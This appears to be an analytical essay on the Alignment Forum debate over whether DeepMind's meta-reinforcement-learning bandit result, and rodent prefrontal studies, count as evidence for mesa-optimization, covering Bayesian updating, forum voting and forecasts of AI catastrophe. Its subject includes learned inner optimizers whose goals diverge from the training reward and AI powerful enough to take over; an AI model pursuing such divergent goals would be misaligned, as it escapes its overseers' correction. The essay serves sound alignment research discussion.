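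In the preprint *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (2026), Sun, Comrie and colleagues recorded from a different prefrontal region while four rats learned a new rule. The rats foraged in a maze with three patches of two reward ports each. While a rat stayed in a patch, its chances of reward there fell, and they recovered only after it left. At first, a reward shifted the rats' neural activity towards staying. After several days, the activity shifted towards leaving, even after a reward, and the rats began to make short visits to poorer patches while the best one recovered. In three of the four rats, activity also came to reset more strongly when the rat entered a new patch, before it knew whether it would be rewarded.

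The way the population of neurons worked together changed, while the strength of coding in individual neurons stayed about the same. Sun and colleagues regard this as support for the view that slow learning shapes the activity that does the fast learning, but they didn't probe synapses directly. The rats had also learned to leave after a reward, which earned them more. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* (Kim, Chow and colleagues, 2025) continued the comparison between prefrontal activity and trained recurrent networks on tasks where the better option switches. The journal eLife judged the work valuable but its evidence incomplete.

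The theory's claim that dopamine acts as the teaching signal is more doubtful. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) gave mice a version of the two-step task. Rewards strongly influenced the mice's later choices, and dopamine activity reflected what the mice had inferred about the task. Yet activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons at the moment of the outcome didn't change later choices.

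This result counts against Wang and colleagues' explanation of the rat experiment, in which dopamine supplied the prefrontal network with information about rewards. If dopamine did that in the two-step task, manipulating it should have misled the mice. The result doesn't refute their main claim, which also attributes quick adjustments to neural activity.

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced their data with a different model. In it, the cortex learns to track the hidden state of the task by predicting what the animal will observe next, while the basal ganglia (deep structures that include the striatum) learn values and actions from dopamine's prediction errors. So a network can learn to adapt quickly without being trained by reward to do so. A broader difficulty is that Wang and colleagues based their outer learner on the standard account of dopamine's error signal, temporal difference learning.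 In *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity*, Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) argue that some of that account's predictions conflict with experiments, and they propose an alternative.

*Meta-learned models of cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors include Botvinick and Wang, proposed a research programme that uses meta-learned networks as models of human thinking. The programme draws on the finding that meta-learning can construct Bayes-optimal learning algorithms. It may explain a good deal about how people learn without settling anything about dopamine. If a person behaves like a meta-learned network, the learning algorithm could have come from that person's experience, from evolution, or from both.

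### If the theory is only partly right

Scholl's argument depends on three claims: that the prefrontal cortex runs a fast learner in its activity, that a slower learner produced it, and that the fast learner's goals can differ from what the slower one rewards. The rodent experiments support the first claim well and the second reasonably well. They also weaken the link to general intelligence, because mice have the structure too. Still, brains and trained networks both develop fast learners on tasks that call for them, which makes it more likely that powerful AI systems will contain such learners.

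If the rival model is right and the cortex learns through prediction, the inner learner mainly supplies beliefs about the situation. It could still mislead the rest of the brain, but the goals would largely come from the basal ganglia, which dopamine trains directly. It would then be less natural to describe the prefrontal cortex as an inner learner with its own goal.

The researchers did not look for conflicting goals in these experiments. The animals worked for water or food, and the researchers counted behaviour that earned more of it as better learning, much as DeepMind did with its networks' rewards. The best evidence that people can turn against their own reward signals is still everyday examples like those Byrnes and Demski used, such as someone refusing a drug or giving up pleasures. Those cases depend on a person understanding how rewards will change them, which nobody has shown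 a network trained on bandit tasks can do.

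## Who changed their minds, and should the result have changed anyone's?

Shah argued that anyone who knows basic RL would expect the DeepMind network to adapt, so the fact that it did is no reason to think mesa-optimization more likely. A commenter called atlas replied that people who know RL shouldn't be much surprised, but people who don't might be justified in concluding that mesa-optimizers arise more easily than they had thought. That would be justified only if the theory implies that something like a mesa-optimizer arises naturally, which atlas found plausible but wasn't sure of.

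Shah agreed, and added that it seemed pretty bad if people on an AI alignment forum didn't know RL. The two hardly differed about when a person should update, but Shah objected to how many readers had found reason to.

### How far should a predictable result move an estimate?

An example with invented numbers makes the point exact. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that networks trained the way DeepMind trained them usually search internally, and let $E$ be the observation that such a network gets better at a bandit with its weights frozen. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

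$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not } H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}\cdot\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the observation was under each possibility. Suppose three readers all start with a probability of 30% for $H$ and are 95% sure that a network that searches would adapt. They differ only in how likely they think a network that doesn't search is to adapt.

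| Reader | Chance of $E$ if $H$ is true | Chance of $E$ if $H$ is false | Likelihood ratio | Estimate of $H$ after seeing $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the theory | 95% | 95% | 1 | 30% |
| Thinks search would help slightly | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 32% |
| Doesn't know the theory | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 45% |

Someone who knows the theory expects even a network without search to adapt, since a running tally is enough for a bandit task, so seeing the network adapt doesn't change their estimate of whether it searches. Someone unfamiliar with the theory may give a network without search only a 50% chance of adapting, and would be right to raise their estimate to 45%.

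When this person later learns the theory, their estimate should return to 30%. It rose only because of the 50% figure, which was a mistake about networks that don't search. Once that figure is corrected to 95%, the same observation no longer favours either possibility. The person has still learned from the paper that trained networks can adapt with frozen weights.

Whether the result should have changed anyone's mind depends on what they meant by mesa-optimization. If it just means learning without gradient descent, Shah's estimate was already close to 100%, so the result could barely raise it. Shah replied to Scholl's joke about panpsychism that if search is nearly everywhere, asking how likely deep RL is to produce mesa-optimizers amounts to asking how likely it is to produce general intelligence. A newcomer to the theory could rightly become much more confident that future systems will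 learn while they run, as atlas suggested, but the theory would justify that confidence even if DeepMind had never run the experiment.

By the same reasoning, the later Sokoban studies should change people's minds more than the bandit results, at least about the type of network they tested. When Bush and colleagues changed a plan inside the network, the agent's route changed to match, which would be surprising if the network didn't plan.

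### Changes of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo was among the first to react to *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*. He found it crazy that learning continued after the weights were frozen, and called this a big deal because it suggested that mesa-optimization was likely and hard to avoid. He also saw it as evidence for the scaling hypothesis, the idea that existing architectures and algorithms will produce very capable AI if the networks are big enough. He reasoned that if a simple network could find its own, faster way to learn, bigger ones might find more efficient internal structures without further human insights.

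After Shah's comment, he wrote that he was now less sure of all this. He guessed that the paper was evidence only for people who hadn't understood the theory well enough to make the prediction. He thought he might have been one of them, and added, "Though I think I would have made the prediction too had I been asked". He wrote this after reading Shah's explanation, which would have made the prediction look easier. If he was right, he already had the knowledge he needed but hadn't used it to ask what a network without search would do. Asking that question first takes little effort and would have helped several people in the thread.

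Demski's first version of *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control* called the result significant evidence that mesa-optimization was common in existing machine learning, and suggestive evidence that inner alignment problems would soon be common. He struck out the sentence and wrote that there was only a small amount of evidence for this. He admitted to Shah that he hadn't read the paper to see exactly what the researchers did, and said he should have expected something relatively unimpressive, like a bandit task.

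He still expected inner alignment problems to be frequent, which he called a significant personal update and attributed to thinking about the issues. He saw no reason why systems shouldn't keep moving along the spectrum from good conditional models to general-purpose learners. Shah said he couldn't see how anyone would think about it otherwise, and Demski replied only that he had previously thought of inner alignment failure as a black swan event, a rare and extreme surprise.

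Demski could reasonably change his estimate without new data because people, unlike the ideal reasoners in textbooks, haven't already drawn every conclusion from what they know. But his new estimate then depends on the argument about the spectrum, which other people can assess without reading the DeepMind paper. Some of the alarm from his first impression may also have remained after he withdrew the reason for it, and he had no easy way to check. He kept working on the subject, and in a later post about obstacles to inner alignment he returned to the difference between mesa-searchers and mesa-controllers.

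Raemon, the LessWrong moderator who had curated Scholl's post, edited his notice to say he no longer particularly endorsed it because of Shah's comment. He hadn't really vetted that comment either, so he said he was agnostic about the post's importance.

Scholl kept his interpretation of the result. In his long reply to Shah, he argued that even if the DeepMind networks did no search, the paper was evidence that learning algorithms tend to produce other learning algorithms that do, provided one found the theory of the prefrontal cortex reasonably plausible and believed that search happens there. Knowing that *Risks from Learned Optimization* discussed the 2016 papers would have made him more inclined to write his post, since people might learn something about how likely a problem is from its closest existing example.

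Shah's reply didn't address the argument about the brain, and POMDP theory doesn't answer it, so evidence that dopamine builds a learner in the prefrontal cortex could shift a well-informed reader's view too. How far it should do so is less clear, because everyone already knew that people plan. The new claim was that one learning process in the brain creates another, which in 2018 rested on qualitative similarities between simulations and animal data, and the brain is only one example.

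Shah also changed his position. In his first comment he doubted Demski's claim about learning in the activations. A day or so later he accepted that description and told Scholl that he objected to a community "updating strongly" on data that basic RL makes highly probable. He apologised for seeming confrontational and said he hadn't meant to target Scholl. Readers who saw only the first comment might well have thought he was denying that the network learned anything.

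### What did the votes show?

Scholl's post had 58 points from Alignment Forum members when Shah criticised it. Shah offered three explanations for the score, which could be combined: readers didn't know RL, they upvoted anything that supported their side, or they believed what posts claimed without checking. He wrote that any of these would be a pretty damning critique of the forum. He later guessed that some readers hadn't checked the details and that others had checked but didn't know enough to see that the result was expected.

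Vaniver objected that even machine learning experts often haven't touched RL because they work on something else. Vaniver also thought that people who want to see their opinion on a forum usually have to post it themselves. Shah replied with an analogy in which someone puts a hand in boiling water, concludes that boiling water is dangerous, and gets the most upvoted post ever on LessWrong, which later posts cite as evidence. Shah said he would not react to this by thinking he should have stated the obvious sooner. He was surprised that readers were changing their minds because of something he expected them to know already.

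Other commenters questioned the score. One pointed out that votes on these sites gain weight as users earn points, so newer posts tend to score higher, and that four other posts had also scored above 50. The difference was probably noise. Another noted that the post had first appeared only on LessWrong, so a moderator must have promoted it to the Alignment Forum by hand. This commenter suspected that readers had taken the promotion as a sign of quality. Someone also suggested that people had skimmed the post without quite understanding the setup.

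Hubinger's upvote didn't mean what Shah took the post's high score to mean. He agreed with Shah about the result but upvoted anyway, because he generally upvotes attempts to engage with the academic literature. He didn't comment because he felt he had nothing to add to his earlier statements, including the 2019 paper. Shah accepted these as sensible reasons but gave it a 98% chance that most of the people who upvoted had not understood the point. He didn't say how he arrived at that figure. Most voters left no comment and nobody surveyed them, so their reasons remain unknown. The written comments are better evidence. Kokotajlo, Demski and Raemon had all treated the result as important, and all three retreated within days of a single explanation. That suggests they hadn't applied the theory, and it counts against the idea that they were defending a side.

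Hubinger's silence had consequences, though. Raemon curated the post mostly on the judgment of two colleagues, partly because he hadn't seen much disagreement. Hubinger had explained his view to another forum member, Adam Shimi, before Shah commented. Wichers had also raised the point about search under the post, and Shah later edited his comment to credit Wichers. When one reader urged Hubinger not to be afraid of repeating himself, he answered that he had limited time. Shah regretted that the incentives worked against intellectual progress, but he didn't think Hubinger's choice was obviously wrong.

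Some people on both sides hadn't read the paper closely. Demski hadn't read it, and Shah had only skimmed it. When Shah first saw Scholl's post, he assumed it was the usual case of people calling an optimal policy "learning" and didn't open it. The theory predicted the result well but was less reliable for judging what other people were claiming about it.

Pongo worried that Shah's criticism would have a chilling effect. Pongo wrote that the forum should be more sceptical when researchers at DeepMind or OpenAI report something that sounds a lot like mesa-optimization, but that it is still good for people to share such reports. Vaniver replied that some chilling effects are desirable, because it is important to push back on claims that are inaccurate or made with the wrong level of confidence. Shah agreed that the effect was possible and would be bad, all else equal, but said he would much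 rather have researchers with good beliefs given their evidence than researchers with lots of evidence and bad beliefs.

When readers began to downvote the post, Shah wrote that he hadn't intended this. Another commenter asked why he wouldn't want a misleading post to lose points. Shah explained that a downvote both makes a post less visible and signals that its author should feel bad, and he wanted only the first effect. He then noticed that people could have withdrawn their upvotes instead. The same commenter suggested that anyone promoting a post should first check that they understand its main point and, if readers are likely to misinterpret it, ask the author for a clarification.

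Learning more RL was the other obvious remedy, but even people who knew the subject had trouble recommending an introduction. Shah thought that people need a field's background knowledge if they want to convince its researchers that their work is risky, learn from its papers or forecast its progress. When asked what to read, he declined to endorse anything firmly because his caveats tend to get lost as advice spreads. TurnTrout, a commenter who had read several RL textbooks, found them boring, old or superficial, and considered a short online tutorial by OpenAI the most useful material for beginners outside a class. This difficulty makes it less surprising that so many readers lacked the habit Shah expected of them.

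### Would problems show up early enough?

Shah also asked Demski whether his change of mind made him expect alignment problems to appear in real systems well before those systems were powerful enough to take over the world. Shah considered this a key claim behind his own relative optimism, and thought that many people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejected it. In an interview a year earlier, he had estimated, very roughly, a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from people worried about the long-term future. One of his main reasons was that he expected AI to develop gradually enough for researchers to notice and correct safety problems.

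Demski's post had already suggested something similar. He thought it was good news that the problem might not surprise researchers, and that they might have time to develop countermeasures while misaligned systems were only moderately capable. But this reassurance depends on the same evidence as the alarm, so it is also weak if the bandit network was hardly an example of mesa-optimization.

A commenter doubted that the institute's researchers rejected Shah's claim, since Yudkowsky seemed to expect that people would see the problems, try to patch them and fail. Shah found it plausible that the real disagreement was about two later steps: whether people who see a problem will probably understand its cause, and whether people who understand it will probably fix it, or hold off on building powerful AI, instead of applying surface patches.

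One participant, who disagreed mainly about that last step, replied with numbers, and Shah answered with his own, though both said they were making the numbers up.

| Question | Commenter | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Can people solve the problems within about 40 years? | About 85% that they are extremely difficult and effectively intractable | About 90% that there are no problems or that people could fix them |
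| Will developers use the fixes? | About 10% that fixes will be cheap enough; if they are, about 90% of large organisations and 50% of small ones would use them | Only something cheap enough to use counts as a fix; under 10% that a team causes a catastrophe by failing to use one |
| How much does one careless small company matter? | Fixes probably need to be highly reliable | Under 10% risk of a catastrophe, and probably under 1% on reflection |

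Shah limited his answers to neural networks and to the problem of getting one system to do what one person intends, so the two columns aren't exactly comparable. The gap in the first row is still very large, and neither of them cited the DeepMind result to defend their position.

The August threads bear on Shah's first step, from seeing a problem to understanding it. Several capable people looked at the same published experiment, whose methods were described in detail, and couldn't agree whether it showed the mesa-optimization they were worried about. So even if a dangerous form of mesa-optimization appeared in a system too weak to do serious harm, researchers might still argue about whether they were looking at it.
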